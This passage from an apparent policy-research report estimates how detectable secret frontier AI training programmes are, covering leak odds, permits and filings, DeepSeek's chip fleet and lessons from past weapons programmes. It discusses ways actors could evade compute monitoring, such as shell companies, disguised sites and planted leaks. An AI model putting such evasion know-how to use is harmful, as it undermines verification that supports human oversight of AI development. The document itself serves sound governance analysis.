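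Evidence on other countries is thinner. American institutions employed or taught 59% of the 675 authors in 2019 and Chinese ones 11%, leaving 30% for the rest of the world. When the Paulson Institute, a think tank, repeated the exercise for 2022, the American share had fallen to 42% and the Chinese share had risen to 28%, again leaving 30%. Across the whole 2019 conference, 30% would have been up to 1,650 authors. Most of them had never worked on a large training run, but a government or company could recruit from this group and add a few people who had.

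Companies in France, Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia have already trained large models, though mostly well below 10^26 FLOP. Perhaps ten to fifteen countries, and a few dozen organisations within them, could assemble 50 capable people for a run of that size if they paid well and hired from abroad. These numbers are a judgement, since nobody has counted. The million unaccounted-for H100e could supply 20 to 30 programmes, and about that many organisations could staff one, so a shortage of staff does little to reduce the maximum number of programmes.

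The shortage of experienced people matters more at 10^27 FLOP. Very few people have kept 170,000 H100s working together for months, and nearly all of them work for the largest American and Chinese companies or their suppliers. An unknown actor would have to hire some of them, and other companies notice that kind of recruitment.

### Insiders

Any member of staff might reveal a secret programme. Baker and colleagues describe two ways inspectors could make this more likely under an international agreement. In a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially check what their employer had declared, regularly meet inspectors in person and report violations anonymously, perhaps for a reward. In interviews, inspectors would question staff on a narrow, agreed range of subjects and look for inconsistencies in their answers.

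Neither method needs new technology, and both can work even if the chips are spread over many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates them as likely to be effective and cites strong precedents. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose using both to enforce limits on research, which leaves far fewer physical traces than a data centre does. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Their caution seems justified, since a state hiding a programme has good reason to choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and it may refuse to let inspectors meet them.

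No such agreement exists today, so outsiders depend on people who decide to talk without any of this protection. The chance that at least one will do so grows quickly with the number of staff. If each person has the same yearly chance *p* of exposing the programme, and each decides independently, then for *n* people over *t* years:

chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

With a yearly chance of one in a thousand per person, the formula gives:

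| People who know | Within one year | Within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 9% |
| 200 | 18% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% |

The one-in-a-thousand rate is an assumption, because nobody has measured it for AI programmes. Fewer people know about the secret training than are on the payroll. A data labeller may believe that the work is for an ordinary product, and an electrician may know only that the building uses a lot of power.

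Assuming that people leak independently makes the result too high. Colleagues share an employer, security rules and often views about whether the work is right, so in some programmes almost everyone is unlikely to talk, and in others many people might. Suppose each person's yearly chance of leaking is 0.01% in nine programmes out of ten and 0.91% in the tenth, where morale is bad. The average is still 0.1%. With 200 people over three years, each of the nine programmes has a 6% chance of a leak, and the tenth is almost certain to have one. The average chance of a leak is then 15%, a third of the 45% in the table.

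A leak also has to reach the public and be believed. An employee might tell only a foreign government, which could keep the information secret, or might post an anonymous claim that looks like any other rumour.

### When AI does more of the work

A programme with fewer people is harder to find by any of these methods, and AI is beginning to reduce the number needed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's August risk report, Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that the company adds to its production software.

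This does not mean Anthropic could do the same work with a small fraction of its staff. In the same report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. If AI made research one and a half times as fast, 100 people could do what used to take 150. At the leak rate used above, and still assuming independence, the chance of exposure within three years would fall from 36% to 26%.

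The number of people needed may fall much further. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic believes it is heading towards a scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. But human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, and a small team could be short of reviewers too. Even if AI does all the engineering, Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, including project leaders and the staff who build and repair data centres.

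Programmes that copy a published recipe will probably shrink first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had practically solved it. Reproducing a frontier training run is much harder, because developers seldom release all the code and data, and a mistake can waste months of computing time.

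A secret programme may also have to use weaker AI models to help with its research. If its staff used Claude or ChatGPT, Anthropic or OpenAI might see what they were working on. They could avoid this by running an open-weight model on their own chips, but the best open-weight models are some months behind. Even so, a copying programme might soon need only 15 technical staff, the bottom of the range. For a team that small, the leak formula gives only a 4% chance of exposure in three years.

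## Reading permits, tenders, filings and leaks

Even a team small enough to keep a secret needs a building, electricity and money, and getting them usually creates paperwork. The law requires some of it to be published. Companies disclose some to win credit or investment, and people leak some to reporters.

### What each kind of record shows

An analyst who has a location starts with its permits. In the United States, data centre builders typically need local permits for construction, water use and air pollution, and many local governments put the documents online. The air permit is often the most useful because it covers the backup diesel generators, which pollute the air. Epoch AI uses it to find the number and capacity of a site's generators. If they are meant to power the whole site, their total capacity roughly equals its peak power. A 30-megawatt site, enough for a training run of 10^26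 FLOP in 100 days, would need ten 3-megawatt generators. Permit applications may also include blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the owner's name.

Counting backup generators can underestimate a data centre's power capacity, though, because some sites have far less backup than they would need at full power. Epoch AI finds this increasingly common at the largest ones. A secret training programme could do without backup, since a run interrupted by a power cut can resume from the last saved copy of the weights. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater data centre in January 2025, so a forecast based on the original plans would have been too early. Some local governments publish no permits online, and practice varies even more outside the United States. Military sites are the hardest case because the government building them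 can also keep the documents secret.

Public bodies usually have to publish a tender, an open invitation to bid, when they buy expensive equipment. The tender names the buyer and describes the goods, and often gives a budget and a delivery date. C4ADS used such documents to find 12 Chinese state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips. Private companies don't have to publish tenders, and armed forces can withhold them for classified purchases.

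The military AI projects that become visible often use models that someone else trained. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and the American policy group SCSP, describes Tianji, a military system whose developer serves 14 high-level Chinese military organisations. Tianji is partly built on a leading American language model. Evidence that an army has bought such a system shouldn't increase the count of frontier developers.

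China also keeps a public register of AI services that regulators have approved for general use. It contained 505 generative services by March 2025. A secret programme has no public users, so it has no reason to register.

Publicly traded companies must publish accounts, which show spending on equipment and sometimes, as with CoreWeave, the number of chips. A lender that takes chips as security for a loan normally registers its claim, and in the United States anyone can search the register. Epoch AI has also found useful details in a tax agreement for a data centre in Texas.

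A private company that funds itself avoids most of this disclosure. DeepSeek did so until 2026 because its parent, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, financed it. Records began to appear once it took outside money. Beliūnas (2026), in *DeepSeek's leaked investor call*, cites a regulatory filing on the first funding round, of about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) covers a second round, completed in October. If DeepSeek lists its shares in Shanghai, it will have to disclose more. 字母榜's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* (2026) describes a June 2026 stock exchange guideline under which AI companies should report their numbers of users, model calls and downloads. The guideline does not list the number of chips.

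Requests to connect to the grid can reveal a project before construction starts. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new large customers in 2024, many of them data centres. Lists of connection requests overstate how much will be built, because developers often apply in several places and then choose one. The lists may also omit the customer's name. An actor that takes over a factory's existing connection does not need to request one, and Chinese grid companies publish little information about connection requests.

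Nobody has to publish technical papers, but researchers want recognition, and small details in a paper can reveal more than its authors intended. In June 2026 Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, disclosed that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. It did not name the chips, but it mentioned that each had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, uses this to rule out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and the newer 950 series, which has at least 112. The older 910B has 64 gigabytes, so it fits Meituan's description.

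Cunningham estimates that the run took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP and lasted about 33 days. The same cluster would need eleven months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Meituan is not one of the six Chinese companies in the public baseline, and outsiders know about its cluster because the company chose to publish.

News reports and leaks can cover things that no filing does, such as private contracts and internal budgets. But their coverage is uneven because reporters follow what interests readers. Dozens of journalists follow DeepSeek, while a military institute of the same size might attract none.

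### Six sources that agree, and five that are one

Epoch AI's work on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, shows how analysts can check records and measurements against each other. Epoch AI compared six estimates of each building's power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. Some came from direct reports of capacity. Crusoe, the site's developer, had published figures for power and chips in its 2024 impact report. Others came from Epoch AI's cooling model and from a calculation of how much power the chips would draw. Epoch AI judged 147 megawatts the most trustworthy figure, well below the range's midpoint of 165.

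The six are not fully independent. The cooling and chip calculations both produce a figure for IT power, which Epoch AI multiplies by the same allowance for cooling and losses. If the right allowance were 1.2 instead of 1.4, both results would be 17% too high but would still agree. A chip count and a power figure from the same company report could also both reflect a plan that the company later changed. Substations and gas turbines provide a better check because their capacity doesn't depend on the allowance or the company report. A secret site would offer fewer checks, since there would be no company report.

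Press coverage often has the opposite problem: many reports rest on one source. In late August 2026, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* gave figures from two people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances. 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) relayed them in Chinese, including an infrastructure bill of 11 billion yuan for January to July, and The Standard in Hong Kong summarised the story in English. On 4 September, 凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) took the same numbers from the magazine *Caijing*, which credited only recent media reports. A reader who found that article first could have mistaken it for confirmation.

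The figures match exactly, which suggests that the reports share a source. People who had measured these amounts separately would rarely arrive at the same rounded numbers for revenue, this year's spending and last year's spending. An analyst should trace each report to its original sources, whether people with direct knowledge or documents, and count those. The September article did include some original reporting, since *Caijing* had spoken to several people involved in the funding round, who put DeepSeek's valuation at 500 billion yuan. The Information had reported the same valuation, so that figure may have had a second source, unless both publications spoke to the same people.

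### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek is a good test of documentary evidence because outsiders argued about its chips for more than a year before its founder's own figures leaked.

The first clue came in May 2023, long before most people had heard of the company, when 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* reported that High-Flyer had spent 1 billion yuan on a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 is roughly a third as fast as an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to about 3,000 H100e. High-Flyer had bought the chips before the United States restricted them and had little reason to hide them. Sherwood News notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also acknowledged the cluster.

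DeepSeek's paper on its V3 model, released in December 2024, reported 2,788,000 hours of computing on H800 chips. Allen explained in testimony to the US House science committee that the paper priced each hour at $2, for a total of $5.576 million. The H800 exchanges data with other chips more slowly than the H100 but computes as fast, so the run was equivalent to about 1,160 H100s working for 100 days.

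DeepSeek's stated chip use for V3 passes a simple check, though some readers suspected that it had used more chips than it admitted. The model's size and training data imply about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To do that in the stated time, each chip needed to reach only 17% of its peak 8-bit speed, about half the utilisation assumed for the runs in this estimate. If a developer had hidden most of its chip hours, its reported figures would probably have implied an implausibly high utilisation.

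The cost was easier to misunderstand, because the $5.6 million covered only computing time for the final run and left out the earlier research, the staff and the purchase of the chips. In January 2025 many people took the figure for the full cost of a leading model, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day. Cunningham thinks a final run may use a fifth or less of a programme's total computation. If so, the allowance used earlier in this report, two to three times the final run, would be too low for some developers.

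Outsiders then tried to estimate DeepSeek's whole fleet. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, claimed on CNBC that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, as Zafar reported in *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*. On 31 January, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, also estimated 50,000 chips, but as a mix of Nvidia's Hopper models, with only about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. If the rest were H20s, which are much weaker, the fleet came to about 24,500 H100e, about half of Wang's figure. *DeepSeek Debates* also put the cost of DeepSeek's servers at $1.6 billion and noted that DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer.

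US officials made allegations that were harder to test. Reuters reported in June 2025 that a senior official, speaking anonymously, had accused DeepSeek of having large volumes of H100s and of trying to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls. Nvidia replied that, according to its review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The official gave no number, so later evidence about the fleet's size can neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

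#### What came out in 2026

Better figures emerged because DeepSeek needed money. On 20 May 2026, Liang spent almost four hours answering investors' questions in a closed meeting. According to The Low Down, a purported transcript began to circulate on the Chinese internet in July. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports that Liang said DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to roughly 20,000 H100s.

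DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Beliūnas points out that Liang's account of pricing agrees with the 545% profit margin that DeepSeek published in March 2025, but this is weak evidence because a forger could have looked up the margin. Two other facts are more persuasive. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported on 23 July that the news service Yicai had seen minutes of an investor meeting in which Liang made the remark in the headline. Two days later, Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company had suspended its second funding round. DeepSeek seems unlikely to have done so over a transcript that was entirely made up.

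A genuine transcript can still contain wrong numbers. Liang was speaking to the company's investors, so stressing the chip shortage helped explain why it needed so much money. But misleading them would have been risky.

| Date | Claim | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | High-Flyer's cluster of 10,000 A100s | 3,000 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek's paper, for V3's final run only | 1,160 for 100 days |
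| January 2025 | Wang, 50,000 H100s | 50,000 |
| January 2025 | Patel and colleagues, 50,000 mixed Hopper chips | about 24,500 |
| May 2026 | Liang, according to the leaked transcript | about 20,000 |

Counting chips by type came closest to Liang's figure for the whole fleet, but the two estimates are 16 months apart. DeepSeek reportedly spent 1.2 billion yuan on AI infrastructure in all of 2025 and 11 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Much of the fleet Liang described was therefore probably new, and DeepSeek must have had a smaller one in January 2025. Patel and colleagues probably overestimated DeepSeek's own capacity, perhaps because they could not separate it from High-Flyer's.

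The spending figure doesn't establish how many chips DeepSeek has access to, because it combines purchases with rentals. Eleven billion yuan is about $1.6 billion, which would buy roughly 33,000 H100s at $50,000 each, including their share of a site, or rent 160,000 for seven months at $2 an hour each. DeepSeek probably didn't rent on that scale, because its revenue of 475 million yuan and reported net loss of 715 million imply costs of about 1.2 billion, too little for it to have recorded most of the 11 billion as rent. It probably spent the money on equipment, deposits or long leases, which accountants treat as assets.

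In January 2025, observers were surprised by how little computation a strong Chinese model had needed, although High-Flyer's cluster had been public knowledge for 20 months. The amount of detail that came out in 2026 also surprised them. Beliūnas calls these the first chip numbers on record from any leading Chinese developer. If the 20,000 figure is right, DeepSeek could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 85 days, but only by using every chip it had.

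The leak left unclear how much DeepSeek's Huawei chips add to its training compute. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 of them, equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. Cunningham finds this ratio reasonable for running finished models but estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the training work of eight to ten Huawei chips. The allocation would equal 10,000 H100e by Liang's ratio, but only 4,000 to 5,000 by Cunningham's ratio for training. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4, its April 2026 model, but nobody has established which chips it used for pretraining.

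### How much the lists miss

Researchers have combined records like these into lists of clusters and data centres. Epoch AI's *Coverage* estimates that its older database of clusters covered only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power in early 2025. Coverage was 43% for Meta, 20% for Microsoft, 10% for Amazon's cloud division and zero for Apple. The database included 20 to 37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs.

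Coverage of Chinese companies was particularly poor. The database included about 2% of the chips Nvidia had designed for sale in China, though it had 10 to 20% of the country's total computing power. The second figure depends on an outside estimate of the Chinese total, and some of the recorded clusters probably use other chips. With coverage this low, a Chinese programme's absence from the database is almost no evidence that it doesn't exist. Epoch AI's newer database of data centres, which has 46% coverage, also consists mostly of American sites.

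Strider and SCSP, which focused on China, searched Chinese-language sources for Chinese-owned AI data centres announced before March 2025 and found 207. An analyst at a Chinese government-affiliated research centre had counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024, so the survey probably missed some, and it could not have found unannounced sites.

Of the 856 organisations that own, run or supply these sites, or whose subsidiaries do, 88 have ties to the Chinese military, the defence industry or bodies under US restrictions. These 88 are worth investigating, but a tie alone is not grounds for suspicion, because even being a registered supplier to the army counts as one.

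### Announced, built and working

Only 106 of the 207 Chinese sites were complete or partly operating. Strider and SCSP put the combined capacity of all 207 sites at more than 750 exaFLOPS (750 × 10^18 operations a second), but announced sites accounted for 395 of these. The other 350 or so included unbuilt phases of partly operating sites. Strider and SCSP expect many of the projects to take five to ten years to reach full capacity.

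The survey also adds up figures for different kinds of arithmetic, because the sources often don't specify which. If the 350 exaFLOPS are all 16-bit, they equal about 350,000 H100s. That averages fewer than 4,000 for each of the 94 operating sites with a known capacity, which is under a quarter of the number needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

Strider and SCSP's total of 750 exaFLOPS is close to the 725 exaFLOPS that the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had estimated for China's AI computing power, but the match is a coincidence and doesn't independently support the total. IDC and Inspur estimated the country's computing power at the time, whereas more than half of Strider and SCSP's total was for sites that had not opened.

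Including planned clusters inflates a count even more for the United States. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom*, using Epoch AI's clusters database, shows about 1,400 exaFLOPS of recorded American capacity in July 2025 and nearly 41,000 planned by 2030. Counting every announced cluster as a working one would have multiplied the American total by 29. The paper leaves out Chinese plans because there is too little information about them.

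Finished sites can also stand idle. ChinaTalk's demand-side estimate assumed that only a fifth of China's AI chips were in use at any moment. A count of secret programmes should include idle chips in the resource ceiling, because their owner could use them, but should not treat them as evidence of a current training run. Sites that exist only on paper should not be included in the ceiling or treated as evidence of a run.

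### False and careless information

Carelessness probably causes more errors than deception does. Strider and SCSP give the number of sites with known capacity as both 184 and 170, and their breakdown by status adds up to 168. A footnote defines an exaFLOPS correctly in words but leaves three zeros off the number, so anyone who copies the number will be off by a factor of a thousand.

Details also change as people repeat them. Beliūnas describes DeepSeek's fleet as 20,000 GPUs (the general name for chips like Nvidia's), while Digital Citizen describes it as having computing power equal to 20,000 H100s. If the fleet is made up of H20s or Blackwells, those are very different amounts of computing power. TechSpot presented $5.576 million as DeepSeek's claimed cost and Patel and colleagues' $1.6 billion as the true cost, although the first figure was for one training run and the second was for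 all the company's servers.

Official records can also disagree for innocent reasons. In July 2025 the United States recorded more than twice as many imports from Taiwan under one tariff code for AI hardware as Taiwan recorded in exports. But across the three codes the Federal Reserve examined, the two countries' totals differed by only about 3%. The two countries had mostly put the same goods under different codes. An analyst who saw only the first code might have suspected diversion, which is a reason to compare the totals first.

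Deliberate deception is harder to measure, because successful cases stay hidden. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that a buyer falsely claimed to be the final user of the servers. A secret programme could likewise apply for permits as a cloud company or describe its site as a cryptocurrency mine. It could also plant a leak that exaggerated or understated its progress.

It helps to ask what the speaker gains from a claim and how hard the claim would be to fake. Wang's company sold data to American AI developers, which stood to benefit from alarm about China, while DeepSeek had good reason not to advertise any restricted chips it had. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. Anyone can write a false transcript in a day, but a false permit would match satellite images only if someone installed real generators and cooling equipment.

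### Searching records with AI

AI tools make it practical to read far more documents than a small team could on its own. Epoch AI often uses them to find permit databases and to search those databases for a particular data centre. When satellite images don't reveal a site's position, searching text sources with these tools often turns up a more precise address. People still have to do some of the searching and inspect the documents to get exact figures.

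Evidence of how well this works is mostly anecdotal. Epoch AI's methodology doesn't state how often the tools miss or misread permits. Strider and SCSP screened more than 2,000 companies on Chinese registers of AI services and flagged 208 for military, defence or sanctions ties, but they gave no error rate either. In the DeepSeek transcript, speech recognition garbled the names of some competitors' models. Readers who know the industry would notice those errors, but they could easily miss a wrong digit in a chip count.

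Researchers could measure a tool's miss rate by giving it only the names of counties with already documented data centres and counting how many of those data centres it misses. The result would apply to sites with documents online, and the tool would probably do much worse on a military site or one whose permits name only a shell company.

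## How well past secret programmes were detected

Satellite searches, customs records and leaks have revealed some diverted chips and unannounced buildings, but nobody can tell from these finds how many others remain undetected. Analysts therefore use detection rates from earlier secret programmes whose history later became public, usually nuclear or biological weapons programmes.

### Five programmes and a false alarm

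| Programme | Began | Exposed | Delay | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons (Biopreparat) | 1973 | 1989 | 16 years | The defection of a laboratory director |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 years | A defector, then inspections after a lost war |
| Syria's reactor at Al Kibar | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside the building |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | 3 years | Intelligence agencies of several states |
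| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | about 2000 | 2002 | 2 years | An exiled opposition group |
| Iraq's supposed weapons programmes | none existed | alleged in 2002 | none | False testimony and misread purchases |

"Exposed" here means that some outside government or group had convincing evidence of the programme, often before the public learned of it. The United States published its evidence on Al Kibar in April 2008, seven months after Israel bombed the reactor. American officials said in 2009 that they had watched Fordow for several years before announcing it.

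The length of each delay also depends on the starting date chosen. Iran admitted to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2003 that it had begun work on centrifuges in 1985, so the delay for Natanz is 17 years if counted from the start of the programme and two if counted from the start of construction. Iran said it decided in 2007 to build Fordow, but the IAEA's satellite images showed construction there between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. An AI programme would raise the same problem, since the delay could be counted from when the actor orders chips, prepares a site or begins training.

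### What gave them away

People with inside access, or material taken from them, supplied most of the decisive evidence, and satellites alone supplied much less. American analysts had found the building at Al Kibar in satellite images but could not tell what it was because Syria had put a plain outer shell around the reactor. Photographs reportedly taken from a Syrian official's computer settled the question in 2007.

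Iraq hid its nuclear weapons programme from inspectors who regularly visited the country. During the 1980s the IAEA checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the coalition had two nuclear sites on its target list. Inspectors later identified more than twenty, according to the US Air Force's Gulf War Air Power Survey. Western agencies had noticed Iraq buying parts for centrifuges but missed its larger effort, which used calutrons, bulky magnetic devices for separating uranium that most experts thought obsolete. A defector described the calutrons after the war, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of them away. An analyst who looks only for large clusters of Nvidia chips could similarly miss an AI developer that uses other hardware.

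The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most discouraging case. Biopreparat, which ran much of it, was officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Western governments became suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Those governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

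Biopreparat employed about 30,000 people at its peak, according to Ken Alibek, its former deputy head. Over 16 years, that is up to 480,000 person-years. If one employee in ten understood the programme's real purpose, it accumulated up to 48,000 person-years of informed work before the leak that exposed it. One leak in 48,000 person-years is about a fiftieth of the illustrative rate used earlier, one in 1,000. At the Soviet rate, 200 people would have about a 1% chance of exposing their programme in three years, compared with 45% at the earlier rate. The Soviet rate is probably near the bottom of the range, because the state watched its scientists closely and seldom let them travel. A secret programme in a similar state might stay secret nearly as well, but one in California almost certainly would not.

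Human sources can also be wrong. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They relied partly on "Curveball", an Iraqi defector in Germany who had invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. They also relied on Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes, which it wanted for rockets. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no weapons stockpiles. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

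Having underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991, intelligence agencies were readier to overestimate them in 2002, and they took the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. The same reasoning would let an analyst add any number of secret AI programmes to the count.

### What intelligence agencies can add

A foreign government may know about a secret programme even when the public does not. Nearly all Americans were unaware of the American atomic bomb project until August 1945, but by then Soviet spies had passed on the design of the plutonium bomb and methods of enriching uranium. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that most of these spies acted out of political conviction. The project could not be selective about whom it hired, and several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies. A rushed AI programme would also struggle to hire selectively, since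 so few people have the experience it needs.

Intelligence agencies can recruit insiders, intercept messages, break into computers and track front companies' purchases. Their satellites also take sharper pictures than commercial ones do. Inspectors can check only the places they know about, so the two main verification studies of 2025, one by Baker and colleagues and the other titled *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rely on states' own intelligence to help find undeclared sites. But agencies rarely publish what they find or how often they are wrong, so outside analysts cannot calculate their detection rate.

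AI may change the balance between these methods. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap and widely available, fill the information environment with noise and disinformation, and perhaps weaken secure communications. It predicts that human sources will matter more as a result. It also notes that security services could use AI to predict where foreign intelligence officers will meet their agents. A state with a secret AI programme would presumably be good at this, so human sources could also become harder to run.

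### From delays to a detection rate

The simplest estimate of the detection rate is the number of detections in the table divided by the total time the programmes spent hidden. The five real programmes were detected after a combined 36 years hidden, so the rate is about 0.14 detections per programme-year. If that rate were constant, a programme would have a 13% chance of being detected within one year and a 34% chance within three.

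An AI programme can be much quicker. Huawei's first AI building at Horinger was running 20 months after builders cleared the land. With a 100-day training run added, the programme would take just under two years and have a 24% chance of exposure before the run ended. If the actor moved its chips into an existing building and only the 100 days counted, the chance would be 4%.

The 14% detection rate is based on five cases, which are far too few for a reliable estimate, and using 17 years for Natanz instead of two would lower it to 10%. A more serious problem is that the table contains only programmes that somebody found, so it overstates how easily such programmes are found. Nobody knows how many are missing, but adding one that stayed hidden for 20 years would reduce the rate from 14% to 9%, and adding two would reduce it to under 7%.

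Some activity became known only because a government chose to reveal it. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium with lasers four years earlier. This was a laboratory experiment, not a weapons programme, but it suggests that small efforts are easier to miss. The five programmes in the table were all large state projects, and four belonged to countries that other governments were already watching with suspicion. A private company or a friendly state would attract less attention.

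The table may understate how quickly programmes were detected, because governments sometimes discover a programme without disclosing it, as the United States did with Fordow. Such a discovery helps analysts inside that government but no one else.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Most of the differences between nuclear and AI programmes make an AI programme harder to find. A country that wants enriched uranium has to buy or make machines with few other uses, and suppliers and customs officers know what to look for. AI chips are ordinary commercial goods that companies buy by the million. The buildings that house them are ordinary too, whereas a reactor or a large enrichment plant is hard to explain unless the country has a civilian nuclear industry.

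Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. In 2008 IAEA inspectors collected uranium particles at Al Kibar, although Syria had demolished the reactor's remains and built a new building there. Training a model releases only heat. Once the run is over, the operator can delete the records, copy the weights onto a few disks and use the chips for something else, so inspectors who arrive a year later may find no evidence of it.

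Searchers would also have less time to detect a secret AI programme. Outsiders discovered Natanz, Fordow and Al Kibar before any of them had started production, and Iraq had enriched very little uranium by 1991. In all four cases, detection could have taken two years and still come early enough to matter, but an AI programme could be finished in that time.

Electricity is the main exception. Fordow was designed for about 3,000 centrifuges, which would probably need a megawatt or less, while a 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 30 megawatts. AI chips are also easier to count when they are made, because far fewer factories make them than make most nuclear equipment.

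Secret AI training is more like a biological weapons programme than a nuclear one because both can be disguised as civilian work. Biopreparat's laboratories could pass for vaccine research, just as a secret training cluster could pass for a cloud company's data centre. Biopreparat also stayed hidden the longest. The nuclear cases alone give four detections in 20 programme-years, or 20% a year, which is probably too optimistic for AI.

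Mauricio Baker, the 2025 study's lead author, had drawn more hopeful conclusions in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). Baker reviewed how verification worked under three kinds of nuclear agreement and then considered AI development that uses thousands of specialised chips. Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had managed. The preparation includes developing secure and affordable ways to check what chips are doing without exposing company secrets. States would also have to set up an inspection system early, even if it was incomplete, and give it the authority to close its gaps quickly once the political will existed.

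That conclusion applies to a future agreement. No state today has to declare its clusters or admit inspectors, so an undeclared cluster breaks no rule and gives nobody a reason to investigate. Detection in the nuclear cases benefited from decades of inspections and intelligence work that do not yet exist for AI.

### The covert project in Plan A

The most detailed attempt to estimate the prospects of a secret AI programme comes from the AI Futures Project. In July 2026 it released a scenario and policy proposal that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The United States and China would agree to locate nearly all existing AI chips, move them to monitored data centres and control the supply of new ones. The plan works only if neither side can make much progress in AI with the chips it hides.

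The group's supplement on covert projects first considers a Chinese effort that begins diverting chips a year before the deal, assuming competent people on both sides. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation". The median estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents.

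AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* assumes a smaller project, with about 500,000 H100e, in the branch of its scenario where China cheats. The world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research and development. The project therefore has 0.25% of the world's total, equivalent to 0.5% of the computing power used for research and development. It would still be enormous by today's standards, and could carry out 29 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or a single run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

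The model's main assumption is that progress depends heavily on computing power, so a project with so little of it moves slowly. One reader of the scenario calculated that the covert project would match top human experts only in about 2043 and reach superintelligence a year later. The plan also tries to limit how much the project can learn from others. Legal developers have to publish their methods, which a covert project could copy, so the agreement slows the search for better methods and lets AI improve mainly through additional chips.

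In the discussion of *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team gave the group's overall estimate of about a 10% chance that a covert project would reach the level of top human experts undetected before 2040. The project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal, and monitoring would make it hard to use the best legal AI systems for its research. The team estimates about a 50% chance that the deal itself would collapse or badly weaken before 2040.

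The 10% is the chance that the project both stays hidden and succeeds, so the other 90% includes projects that stay hidden but are too slow, as well as those that are detected. At the historical detection rate of 14% a year, about a quarter of programmes would remain undetected after ten years, and the 10% would then imply a 40% chance of success for a project that stayed hidden. If half of such projects stayed hidden, the implied chance of success would be 20%. Estimating the number of secret programmes requires the chance of staying hidden by itself, which can't be derived from the 10% alone.

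#### How realistic the chip estimate is

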